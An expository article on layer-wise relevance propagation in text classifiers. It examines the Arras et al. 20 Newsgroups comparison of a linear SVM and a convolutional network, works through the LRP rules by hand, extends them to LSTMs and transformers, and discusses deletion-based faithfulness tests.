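# Word relevance in text classifiers, and whether deep networks represent classes more robustly than linear models

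## The claim, the two kinds of classifier and the meanings of "robust"

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. It computes a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for dividing such a score among the words of the document. Each word's share, which can be positive or negative, is its relevance.

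In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) used LRP to compare a linear model, which adds up weighted word counts, with three small neural networks. The data came from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of posts from twenty internet discussion groups on subjects such as medicine, space flight and computer graphics. They trained the classifiers on 11,314 posts and tested them on 7,532 others. The linear model put 80.10% of the test posts in the right group, and the best neural network got 80.19% right, about seven posts more. But the network's highest relevance scores went to words about the topic, while some of the linear model's went to personal names and pronouns.

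The experiment's measurements are far from enough to show that the network has learned what the topics are about while the linear model has learned only word statistics, or to conclude from this that deep networks represent classes more robustly than linear models do.

### A linear model on word counts

The linear model in the study is a bag-of-words model: its input contains which words occur in a document and how often, but not their order. The training posts contained 70,631 different words, so Arras and colleagues turned every post into a list of 70,631 numbers, nearly all of them zero. For a word that does occur, they multiplied its count by a factor that grows with its rarity,

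$$1+\log\frac{1+N}{1+n_w},$$

where $N$ is the number of training documents and $n_w$ the number of those that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs in every training post gets a factor of 1, and a word that occurs in only nine of the 11,314 gets a factor of about 8. (The usual name for this weighting is TFIDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency".) They then rescaled each list to the same overall length, so that a long post does not get a higher score merely for being long.

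The score of a class $c$ is a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$s_c=\sum_i w_{c,i}\,x_i+b_c.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value for word $i$, and $w_{c,i}$ is the weight of that word for class $c$. With twenty classes, the model has about 1.4 million weights. The study used a support vector machine (SVM), a training method that chooses the weights to leave the widest possible gap between the documents of one class and all other documents.

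Such a model is easy to interpret because a word's contribution to a score is its weight times its value. But a word that never occurred in training has no weight and adds nothing to any score. A bag-of-words input also doesn't mark related words as related. "Doctor" is as far from "physician" as it is from "polygon", so the model has to learn separate weights for "doctor" and "physician".

### A convolutional network on word embeddings

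The networks took word embeddings as input. An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a word, and words with similar uses get similar lists. These had 300 numbers per word and came from word2vec, a program that learns embeddings from unlabelled text by predicting a word from the average of the embeddings of the words around it. Arras and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed while training the networks. So the networks started with information about word similarity that did not come from the newsgroups.

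On top of the embeddings sits a layer of filters. In the best of the three networks a filter is a set of 600 weights, enough to cover two neighbouring words. The network slides the filter along the text, computes a weighted sum at every position and sets negative results to zero. Of all the results for one filter it keeps only the largest:

$$x_j=\max_t\;\max\bigl(0,\ \langle f_j,u_t\rangle+b_j\bigr).$$

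In this formula $f_j$ is the filter, $u_t$ is the embeddings of the two words at position $t$ joined end to end, and $b_j$ is a constant. With 800 filters, a post of any length becomes 800 numbers. These numbers are the network's internal representation, from which it computes the class scores. The last layer, the readout, is a weighted sum plus a constant, like the linear model, but it uses these 800 learned values instead of 70,631 word counts.

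Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, found that the common view of such a network, in which each filter detects one kind of short phrase, is roughly right but oversimplified. Filters in their networks, which sorted reviews into positive and negative, often responded to several unrelated families of phrases. Many of the maxima also carried no information, because a filter's result is highest somewhere in every text, even one without a matching phrase. In a model that classified film reviews, discarding about 44% of the maxima slightly raised accuracy.

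The maximum also matters for the newsgroup comparison, because a phrase yields the same maximum whether it occurs once or ten times in a post, whereas in the linear model every repetition raises the count. The network is therefore partly independent of word counts even before training. In the smallest network in the study, each filter covers a single word, so the scores depend only on which words are present, not on their order or number. This network still reached 79.79%.

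The network called "deep" here has few layers. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), in which Arras, Horn and colleagues first applied LRP to text, lists the layers of the same design: one convolutional layer, the step that sets negative values to zero, the maximum and the readout. Excluding the ready-made embeddings, the best network has roughly half a million trained parameters, about a third as many as the linear model.

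Text classifiers today are more often transformers, which are networks with many stacked layers. Each layer recomputes the vector for every word from the vectors of the other words in the text. Developers first train a transformer such as BERT to fill in masked words in a large body of text. They then attach a linear readout and continue training on labelled documents, as *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes.

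### Four things called robust

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose a definition of "robust" that helps distinguish its uses. Under this definition, something is robust if it stays stable within a set tolerance while something else changes within a set range. A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it names both what should stay stable and what changes.

In the newsgroup result, relevance concentrates on words related to the class, such as "symptoms" for medicine, rather than words like "she". This describes one trained model on one set of documents. Because nothing is varied, it isn't robustness of any kind under Freiesleben and Grote's definition. Calling it "robust" requires the further claim that topic words will still predict the class in other data.

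A second use of "robust" describes explanations that change little when a model is retrained. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a transformer that differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the readout and the neurons that training switches off at random. They kept copies of equivalent accuracy, chose texts on which all of these agreed, and measured how well each copy's relevance scores correlated with the average of the others. The scores came from an extension of LRP to transformers, which preserves the total score from layer to layer (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). In one test, ten-word sentences contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other, and the correlations were close to perfect. When a random word replaced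 "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7.

Explanations can also be more or less robust to small edits to the text. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) reports that misspellings substantially changed the attributions (the scores that a method assigns to parts of the input) in about 770 of 872 sentences while the predicted label stayed the same. Deleting the least important word had little effect on most sentences, so robustness depends heavily on the kind of edit. The effect of paraphrasing falls somewhere in between, if results from different studies can be compared at all. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that paraphrasing lowered a stability score for BERT on film-review sentences from 0.110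 to 0.095.

Finally, "robust" can mean that a classifier stays accurate under distribution shift, a difference between its training texts and the texts it has to classify in use. This sense matters most to someone choosing a classifier, and *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, treats it as a main line of robustness research, covering changes of dialect, speaker and domain. Models that are equally accurate on ordinary test data can still differ under shift. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, a transformer lost 12.9 points of average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank articles, whatever the decision threshold) when the test articles covered new topics, while the linear model lost 5.2. The transformer was marginally ahead under a shift in time. In *Baszta* (2026), a transformer safety classifier scored slightly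 higher than a bag-of-words model, 0.496 against 0.462, on Polish text unlike the training data.

A classifier can have one of these properties and lack another. A classifier for the "John" and "James" sentences has almost perfectly stable explanations, but it relies on a spurious feature, one that goes with the class in the training data but not in general. The name separates the classes only because the experimenters put it there. Conversely, one retrained copy of a network might rely on "symptoms" and another on "treatments". Their explanations would disagree, even though both copies would assign relevance to medical words.

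### From word relevance to robust representations

An argument from the newsgroup comparison to the claim that deep networks represent classes more robustly needs six premises.

1. The relevance scores report what the classifier uses. The term for this is faithfulness. For the linear model it is close to arithmetic, since a word's share is its weight times its value. For the network it depends on the propagation rules. A sensible-looking result is no proof of it, and Loncour and colleagues keep faithfulness apart from plausibility, which is how understandable and convincing an explanation is to a person.

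2. The network's scores fall on better words. Somebody has to judge which words are better, and Arras and colleagues describe their own judgement from the word lists as subjective.

3. Depth is the cause. The two classifiers also differ in their input and in the use of a maximum. A linear model on embeddings would have helped to separate these influences, but the study did not include one. Arras and colleagues themselves credit the maximum with concentrating relevance on few words, and the embeddings with giving relevance to words that never occurred in the training posts.

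4. The pattern is stable. It would have to recur when someone retrains the network or edits the texts slightly, and on collections other than 20 Newsgroups. The study reports one network for each of three filter sizes and gives word lists for only one of them.

5. Such a pattern goes with better generalisation, meaning higher accuracy on new kinds of text. The newsgroup test gives no sign of this. Its test posts come from a different period than its training posts, so some shift is already present, and the two classifiers tied.

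6. The internal representation is what is better. Relevance attaches to input words, and an advantage there could come from the embeddings, which the network received ready-made. The linear model, for its part, has no internal representation beyond its word counts.

Part of the claim can survive if one of its premises is false. If the advantage comes from the embeddings and not from depth, a linear model on embeddings should show it too, and the result would be about inputs instead of architectures. If word relevance that looks sensible has no connection with accuracy on new texts, the network would still be easier to explain, but a user who expects unfamiliar documents would have no reason to prefer it.

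### Who claimed what

Arras and colleagues claimed only a small part of this. They say the network has more "explanatory power", which they measure by how well relevance-weighted summaries of the posts can be sorted by topic. They also call the network more comprehensible for humans and "potentially more useful for other applications". They write cautiously about word counts, saying that the network "seems less affected by word count regularities". Their wording softened between versions. In the preprint, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), the network outperforms the linear model "in terms of explainability". The journal version has "subjective human interpretability" instead.

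They write that the linear model lacks expressive power because it has no hidden layers or filters and no access to word similarity, and that these limitations sometimes lead it to treat spurious words as relevant. This is close to the premise about depth, but the explanation depends on word embeddings as well as layers, and it concerns which words get relevance, not how accurate either model would be on other text.

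Three of the same researchers gave the comparison a larger role in a tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), where they present it as a case of model validation. They reason that error on held-out data is only a proxy for the true error, so a person should also inspect what a model relies on. They also describe two image classifiers that were about equally accurate at recognising horses, although one relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures. They argue that removing the tag would make that model less accurate but would not affect the other, a deep network. They make no similar prediction about how a change in the data would affect the accuracy of the newsgroup classifiers.

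In the tutorial's introduction, Montavon and colleagues also ask for evidence that high accuracy comes from "a proper problem representation" and not from artifacts in the data. But they define the understanding they seek as functional, meaning that they characterise a model's behaviour from the outside and do not try to explain its internal representations. A reader could still easily take the newsgroup comparison as evidence of a proper representation. Neither Montavon and colleagues nor Arras and colleagues state that deep networks represent classes more robustly. That claim is an inference from the two groups' work.

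## How relevance propagation assigns a score to each word

LRP explains one class score at a time. The user picks a target class, which can be the classifier's prediction, the true class or any other. A word that raises the score for that class gets positive relevance, and a word that lowers it gets negative relevance. In the newsgroup study, Arras and colleagues applied LRP to the raw scores rather than to the probabilities the network computes from them.

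The relevances must add up to the score, and in a network they must do so in every layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this property, called conservation, to the way an electric current splits and rejoins in a circuit without loss. Conservation lets a reader take each relevance as a share of the score, but it doesn't determine how large the shares are. A method that assigned the whole score to the first word of every document would satisfy it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that a good division must also meet other criteria, for example in how an input's relevance relates to its effect on the score. LRP therefore uses rules that tie each share to what the input contributed.

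### The linear model

For a linear model one rule is enough:

$$R_i=w_i x_i+\frac{b}{D}.$$

The relevance of word $i$ is its weight times its input value, plus an equal share $b/D$ of the constant $b$, where $D$ is the number of different words in the document.

Suppose a post contains two different words with input values 0.8 and 0.6. Their weights for the target class are 2.5 and −0.5, and the constant is 0.2. The score is 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.9. Each word's relevance is its input value times its weight, plus half the constant. The first word gets 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1 and the second gets −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, which add up to the score of 1.9.

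The constant can be divided in different ways, because no word contributed it. In *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017) divide it by the size of the whole vocabulary instead of by $D$. With the 70,631 words of the newsgroup model, the two words in the example would get almost exactly 2.0 and −0.3, and nearly all of the 0.2 would go to words that the post doesn't contain. Horn and colleagues add up relevances over all documents of a class to draw word clouds, where their choice is harmless because adding the same amount to every word doesn't change the ranking. Dividing by $D$ gives each word a larger part of the constant in short posts, which can change the sign of a small contribution. A word that contributed −0.05 in the example would get a relevance of +0.05.

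A bag-of-words model has one input value for each distinct word, so LRP gives each word a single relevance. If "orbit" occurs five times in a post, all five occurrences have the same relevance, regardless of the surrounding words. For the network, LRP assigns a separate relevance to each position in the text.

### The convolutional network

LRP needs a rule for each kind of step a network takes between the words and the score. The newsgroup network has three kinds: the weighted sums in the filters and the readout, the step that sets negative results to zero (rectified linear unit, or ReLU), and the choice of each filter's largest result (max-pooling). LRP goes through these steps in reverse order.

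At a weighted sum, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. If the sum $j$ has $n$ inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$ and a constant $b_j$, and already holds the relevance $R_j$, it passes the following amount to input $i$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i w_{ij}+\frac{1}{n}(b_j+\epsilon_j)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}+b_j+\epsilon_j}\;R_j.$$

The relevance of an input that feeds several sums is the total of what it receives from each. The constant is divided equally among the inputs, as in the linear model. The term $\epsilon_j$ is a stabiliser, equal to 0.01 when the sum is positive or zero and −0.01 when it is negative. It matters when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 5.000 and −4.999 to a sum of 0.001 that has a relevance of 1. Their relevances would be 5,000 and −4,999 without the stabiliser, and are about 455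 and −454 with it, which is still large for such a small sum. The two relevances add up to 1 in both cases.

ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. Max-pooling sends all of a filter's relevance to the position where that filter had its largest result. In the last step, each of the 300 numbers in a word's embedding gets its own relevance score, and the sum of these scores is the relevance of the word at that position.

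A network with two input words, two filters and two-dimensional embeddings is small enough to calculate by hand. In this example, the embedding of "orbit" is (1, 0) and that of "the" is (0.2, 0.4). Each filter covers one word. The filters have weights (2, 0) and (−1, 3), with no added constants. The readout weights for the target class are 1.5 and −0.5.

| | Filter (2, 0) | Filter (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
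| Result for "orbit" | 2 | −1, set to 0 |
| Result for "the" | 0.4 | 1 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 |
| Readout weight | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to the score | 3.0 | −0.5 |

This example sets the stabiliser to zero to keep the numbers round. The score is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, so at the readout the first filter gets a relevance of 3.0 and the second gets −0.5. Each filter's relevance goes to the word where that filter had its maximum, so "orbit" gets 3.0 and "the" gets −0.5.

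Within "orbit", only the first number of the embedding contributed to the filter's result, so it receives all of the 3.0 relevance. Within "the", the two numbers contributed 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to a result of 1. Multiplying these contributions by the result's relevance of −0.5 gives the two numbers relevances of 0.1 and −0.6. The relevances add up to 3.0 for "orbit" and −0.5 for "the", which together equal the score of 2.5. With the stabiliser at 0.01, the two words' relevances would be 2.993 and −0.493.

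"The" also produced 0.4 in the first filter, but it receives no relevance from that result because 0.4 was not the maximum. A second "orbit" in the text would also receive no relevance, because it would tie with the first for the maximum and, according to Arras and colleagues, max-pooling in the newsgroup network selects the first.

The real network differs mainly in scale. Each filter covers two neighbouring words, so its relevance goes to the 600 embedding values of one word pair, in proportion to their contributions, and both words can receive some of it. A word receives relevance from every filter whose maximum lies on a pair that contains it. If there is no such filter, the word's relevance is exactly zero.

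### Sensitivity analysis and gradient times input

Sensitivity analysis, the method with which Arras and colleagues compared LRP, doesn't divide the score at all. It asks how steeply the score would change if an input value changed a little, and it squares that slope:

$$R_i=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

In the small network, the slopes for the two embedding numbers of "orbit" are 1.5 × 2 = 3 and 0, and their squares add up to 9. For "the", the slopes are −0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 and −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. Their squares, 0.25 and 2.25, add up to 2.5, which equals the score only by coincidence. These sums are the relevance values that sensitivity analysis gives the two words. Both are positive, although "the" lowers the score, and they add up to 11.5, the squared length of the slope vector.

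Examples from real texts show the effect of losing the sign. In their first study of text, Arras and colleagues explained a post from the space-flight group with several target classes. LRP gave the word "ride" strongly negative relevance whenever the target class was not motorcycles, whereas sensitivity analysis marked it as mildly relevant, without showing that it was evidence against those classes. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) lists the words with the highest scores for the class "very positive" in film-review sentences. The list from sensitivity analysis includes "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The list from LRP includes "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "screen" and "wall".

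Sensitivity analysis also doesn't account for whether a feature is present. For the linear model it reduces to the squared weight $w_i^2$, as Samek and colleagues note, so a word has the same score in every document, including those where it doesn't occur. In Montavon and colleagues' example, sensitivity analysis identifies what makes an image "more/less a car" rather than what makes it a car.

Multiplying the slope by the input value restores both the sign and the dependence on presence. This method, gradient times input, gives "orbit" 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3.0 and "the" 0.5 × 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.4 = −0.5, the same as LRP. The agreement follows from the proportional rule. Suppose that a sum with the value $z_j$ holds the relevance $z_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the slope of the score with respect to that sum. At the score itself this is true, with a slope of 1. Without constants or a stabiliser, input $i$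 then gets

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_j g_j=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}g_j,$$

and the last sum is the slope of the score with respect to $x_i$. The relevance of the input is again its value times its slope, so the argument repeats one layer further down. ReLU and max-pooling don't disturb it, because slopes and relevance pass through the same positions.

LRP with the proportional rule and gradient times input therefore agree in networks made of weighted sums, ReLU and max-pooling, if there are no constants and the stabiliser is close to zero. Adding a constant of 0.4 to the readout of the small network raises the score to 2.9 and makes the two methods disagree. LRP gives each filter half of the constant, so "orbit" gets 3.2 and "the" gets −0.3. Gradient times input still gives them 3.0 and −0.5, which add up to 0.4 less than the score.

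In another version of LRP, a constant keeps its own share of the relevance. Arras, Montavon and colleagues use this version by default in their sentiment study. In the small network, it brings the word relevances back to 3.0 and −0.5, which no longer add up to the score. Whether LRP conserves the score exactly or only approximately therefore depends on how an implementation treats constants. The newsgroup network has constants in its filters and its readout. Arras and colleagues shared these among the inputs, so the network's relevances are not exactly gradient times input.

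### Other rules and deep Taylor decomposition

The proportional rule is one of several that satisfy conservation. Another common one treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'}(x_{i'}w_{i'j})^+}-\beta\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'}(x_{i'}w_{i'j})^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

The plus sign keeps only positive contributions and the minus sign only negative ones. Negative contributions receive no relevance when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, and negative relevance when $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. Samek and colleagues report that the second setting produces sharp pictures for a wide range of image networks.

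For max-pooling, Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the relevance among all positions in proportion to their results, instead of giving it all to the position with the largest result. They recommend this so that relevance changes continuously with the input. If the largest result received everything, a tiny change in the input could move all the relevance between two nearly tied positions, although the score would hardly change.

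In the small network, these choices lead to quite different explanations of the same score. Each row of the table changes one rule and leaves the others as they were.

| Rule | "orbit" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, winner takes all | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| The same with a stabiliser of 10 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Max-pooling relevance divided in proportion to the results | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ at the readout | 2.5 | 0.0 |
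| $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ at the readout | 5.0 | −2.5 |

Every row adds up to 2.5. Depending on the rule, "the" counts against the class, for it, or not at all. Some of the differences are artefacts. A stabiliser of 10 is far too large for sums of this size, and as it grows, the relevance approaches an equal split. The last row overstates the role of "the" because the rule fixes the total negative relevance however large the negative contributions are. If "the" contributed only −0.05 instead of −0.5, its relevance would be −2.95.

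Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus a linear term for each input. If the function is zero at the reference point, the linear terms alone approximate its value, and each term can serve as the relevance of its input. Doing this for a whole network at once is difficult because a suitable reference point is hard to find and the approximation is poor far from it. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron (a single computed value in the network) at a time, layer by layer.

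To find the reference point for a ReLU neuron whose constant is zero or negative, one lowers only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron's value reaches zero. One can do the same at the readout of the small network. The first filter has a positive weight, so its value is lowered from 2 to 1/3, where the score is zero. The score drops by 1.5 × (2 − 1/3) = 2.5, and the first filter receives all of this as relevance. The second filter receives none because its value did not change. This is the rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which the derivation gives in general.

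Montavon and colleagues recommend such rules as the default. The derivation assumes that a neuron's relevance is its value times a positive, roughly constant factor, which is only approximately true below the top layer. For inputs that can be negative, such as word embeddings, the derivation gives a first-layer rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values.

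Unlike the default rules, the proportional rule that Arras and colleagues used for text produces negative relevance. Montavon and colleagues mention its success in text categorisation. They advise users who are unhappy with the default to try several rules and keep the one that does best when inputs are deleted in order of relevance. A user who chooses a rule this way can no longer use the same test as independent confirmation of that choice. Samek and colleagues state that no single rule suits all models and data.

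This choice also affects the comparison between the newsgroup classifiers. Part of the concentration of relevance on a few words that Arras and colleagues attribute to max-pooling comes from assigning all the relevance to the position with the highest filter output. Dividing it proportionally would give some relevance to every position where the filter's output was positive.

### Gates in LSTMs

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text word by word and updates a set of memory values. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control what enters, stays in and leaves the memory. The network multiplies a signal by a gate, so a gate of 0.9 lets most of the signal through and a gate of 0.1 lets through very little. Rules for sums do not apply directly to these products, because neither factor in a product has a contribution of its own.

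*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares four ways of dividing the relevance of such a product between the gate and the signal. The first gives all of it to the signal, and the second splits it equally. The other two split it in proportion to the values that enter the gate and the signal, one using their signs and the other ignoring them. The results below are for a product with a relevance of 1 and values of 3 for the gate and −1 for the signal.

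| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | 1 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional, with signs | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Proportional, without signs | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All four conserve relevance. Yet when the researchers deleted words in order of relevance, only the first rule did clearly better than a random order. (The section "Whether the scores report what the classifier uses" takes up tests of this kind.)

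The 2017 sentiment study introduced this rule, arguing that a gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product gets little relevance from the layers above. The 2019 study adds a justification by deep Taylor decomposition. At the nearest point where the product is zero, the signal is zero and the gate keeps its actual value, so the gate's linear term is zero. The rule matches the decomposition exactly if the signal passes through no further nonlinear function or only through ReLU. The match is approximate in standard LSTMs, which apply the S-shaped function tanh to the signal.

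At every step, the LSTM's forget gate multiplies what the memory holds, so an earlier word's contribution shrinks on the way forward. The word's relevance shrinks by the same factors on the way back. With a forget gate of 0.9 at each step, 12% of the relevance is left after twenty words. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also propose LSTMs that are easier to explain, including one that never forgets and one without any gates.

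In an LSTM, a word's relevance can depend on its neighbours. In the sentiment study, "n't" had negative relevance for the class "very negative" when followed by "waste", and positive relevance when followed by "worth". A linear model on single-word counts cannot show this, because it has only one weight per class for "n't".

### Attention and normalisation in transformers

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that the original LRP was made for image networks and cannot be applied directly to the attention layers of a transformer. In an attention layer, each word has three vectors, called the query, key and value. Multiplying one word's query by another's key gives a raw score for how much the first word should draw on the second. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output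 for a word is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Before or after the attention layer, a normalisation step, usually LayerNorm or a simpler variant, rescales the numbers in each word's vector to a standard size.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and LayerNorm as the main reasons why simple gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. It treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, which makes the output a weighted sum of value vectors. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that this is the same as the LSTM rule, with the attention weight as the gate and the value vector as the signal. A word therefore gets relevance for the content its value vector contributes to the representations of other words, but none for its effect on the attention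 weights.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance flow through the attention weights too. They first divide the relevance of the output among the individual products of weight and value, in proportion to their size. Each product then passes half to the value and half to the weight. They derive the equal split from deep Taylor decomposition and also from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. In LSTMs the equal split had been close to useless. One difference is that in AttnLRP the half that goes to the weight must still pass through softmax, where it meets a rule of its own:

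$$R_i=x_i\Bigl(R_i^{\text{out}}-s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Bigr).$$

Here $x_i$ is a raw score, $s_i$ is the weight softmax computes from it, and $R_i^{\text{out}}$ is the relevance of that weight. Softmax turns raw scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first raw score gets a relevance of 1 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.269 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.731 of the relevance goes to no input.

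Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance. Softmax produces equal positive weights even when all raw scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. They treat that part like a constant that keeps its share of the relevance. They say earlier variants that assigned all the relevance to the inputs could become numerically unstable.

Normalisation causes a different problem. If every number in a word's vector doubles, the normalised vector stays almost the same. Gradient times input therefore assigns the numbers, as a group, almost none of the relevance, and an implied constant absorbs over 99% of it. AttnLRP solves this by treating the divisor as a fixed number, a method it adopts from the 2022 work. Each value then has one input and one output, so relevance passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues show that deep Taylor decomposition gives the same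 rule if the reference point is zero.

Word relevances from AttnLRP do not in general add up exactly to the score, because softmax and the constants in the network absorb part of the relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues suggest checking an implementation by setting all constants to zero, since the relevances from standard LRP must then add up to the score. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers also ignored positional encodings, which give the network information about word order. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that this violates conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a word's position rather than its meaning.

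There is no general rule yet for choosing between fixed attention weights and AttnLRP. Arras, Puri and colleagues compared the two when explaining how language models choose between singular and plural verbs. They divided the difference between the two verb scores among the input words. AttnLRP identified the subject of the sentence more accurately in BERT and Llama 3, but fixed weights were more accurate in GPT-2. They could not explain why the models differed, since most of their components are similar.

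### Software and recent uses

For years LRP required special software that replaced the backward pass of every layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues describe a simpler method and provide proofs for it. A programmer rewrites a few steps of the model so that their outputs stay the same but their slopes change, and ordinary gradient times input on the altered model then gives the LRP relevances. To split a product's relevance equally between its factors, the altered step computes half the product normally and adds the other half as a number that the software treats as a constant. This halves the slope and the relevance of each factor. Their program, LRPx, computed AttnLRP 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters.

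The original AttnLRP software requires a modified copy of each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, a program that attaches rules to elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. With rules for 47 types of operation, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. The models included Mamba, a type of network without attention, for which *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) had provided separate rules.

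The main obstacle was that software for training networks doesn't store all the numbers LRP needs. It stores only what it needs to compute gradients, which for an addition is nothing, whereas LRP needs the values of the two terms. DynamicLRP postpones the addition step until it finds the terms, or can recompute them, further back in the network.

It can be unclear which rule is right for an operation, even when a method covers many operations. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms according to their absolute values. If a sum of 3.0 and −0.5 has a relevance of 2.5, the terms would get 2.14 and 0.36, so the term that lowered the sum would count as positive evidence. The proportional rule would give them 3.0 and −0.5.

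Researchers have also used LRP for more than explaining single decisions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the gradient-times-input form of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series, to find which inputs influence which outputs. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many cases and uses this average in place of the average squared slope, which sensitivity analysis measures. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, which was LRP's most visible advantage in the word lists, but the direction of an effect isn't needed to determine whether one series influences another.

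## Whether the scores report what the classifier uses

The argument's first premise is that relevance goes to the words the classifier depends on, which conservation alone doesn't ensure. To check this, researchers need a test that doesn't rely on LRP, and the usual one is to delete words. If a word with high relevance supports a class, deleting it should lower the score for that class.

### Deleting words

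Arras and colleagues first ran this test in 2016, on the network with two-word filters. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each by setting the words' embeddings to zero. They computed the relevances once, on each intact post, and then deleted words in order of LRP relevance, in order of sensitivity scores, or at random, averaged over ten runs.

They first took posts that the network had classified correctly and deleted words in order of relevance to the true class, starting with the most relevant. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP, more slowly with sensitivity analysis and most slowly with random deletion. They then took misclassified posts and deleted the words with the lowest relevance to the true class first. If negative relevance marks evidence against a class, removing such words should correct some mistakes, and accuracy did rise most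 with LRP. With sensitivity analysis, it rose less than with random deletion. Sensitivity analysis scores words by squared slopes, which are never negative, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly affect the class score.

The 2017 study by Arras and colleagues repeated both experiments on all three networks and added a third, which deleted the words that most supported a wrong prediction. LRP again brought the largest gain in accuracy. The networks with two-word and three-word filters lost accuracy faster than the one with single-word filters, presumably because deleting a word also obscures its neighbours.

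These curves show that LRP ranks words better than sensitivity analysis does, which is a modest result. Gradient times input would have been a stronger baseline, but on this network it is nearly the same as LRP.

The two methods differ more on LSTMs. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences. They measured the loss of accuracy on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and a brute-force method, which tests the removal of each word beforehand, scores 100. LRP scored 97, gradient times input 66 and sensitivity analysis 35. A version of LRP that splits relevance equally between gate and signal scored −3, slightly worse than random deletion. When they started from misclassified sentences and removed the least relevant words first, LRP scored only 49, still ahead of gradient times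 input at 31.

A word's relevance and the effect of deleting it are different quantities, even in a very simple network. In the two-word example of the previous section, "orbit" has a relevance of 3.0. Deleting it lowers the first filter's maximum to 0.4, which comes from "the", so the score falls by 2.4, from 2.5 to 0.1. If "orbit" occurs twice, deleting either copy leaves the score unchanged, although the first copy still has a relevance of 3.0. Deletion tests can therefore show whether a method ranks the words sensibly, but they are weak evidence of whether each word's relevance is the right size.

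Arras and colleagues did not use deletion to compare the network with the linear model. Deleting a word from a bag of words removes all its occurrences, and any rescaling afterwards increases every remaining value, whereas deleting a word from the network's input blanks a single position. A steeper deletion curve for one classifier would therefore not show that its relevances are more accurate. The test can still help someone choose between LRP and sensitivity analysis for a given network.

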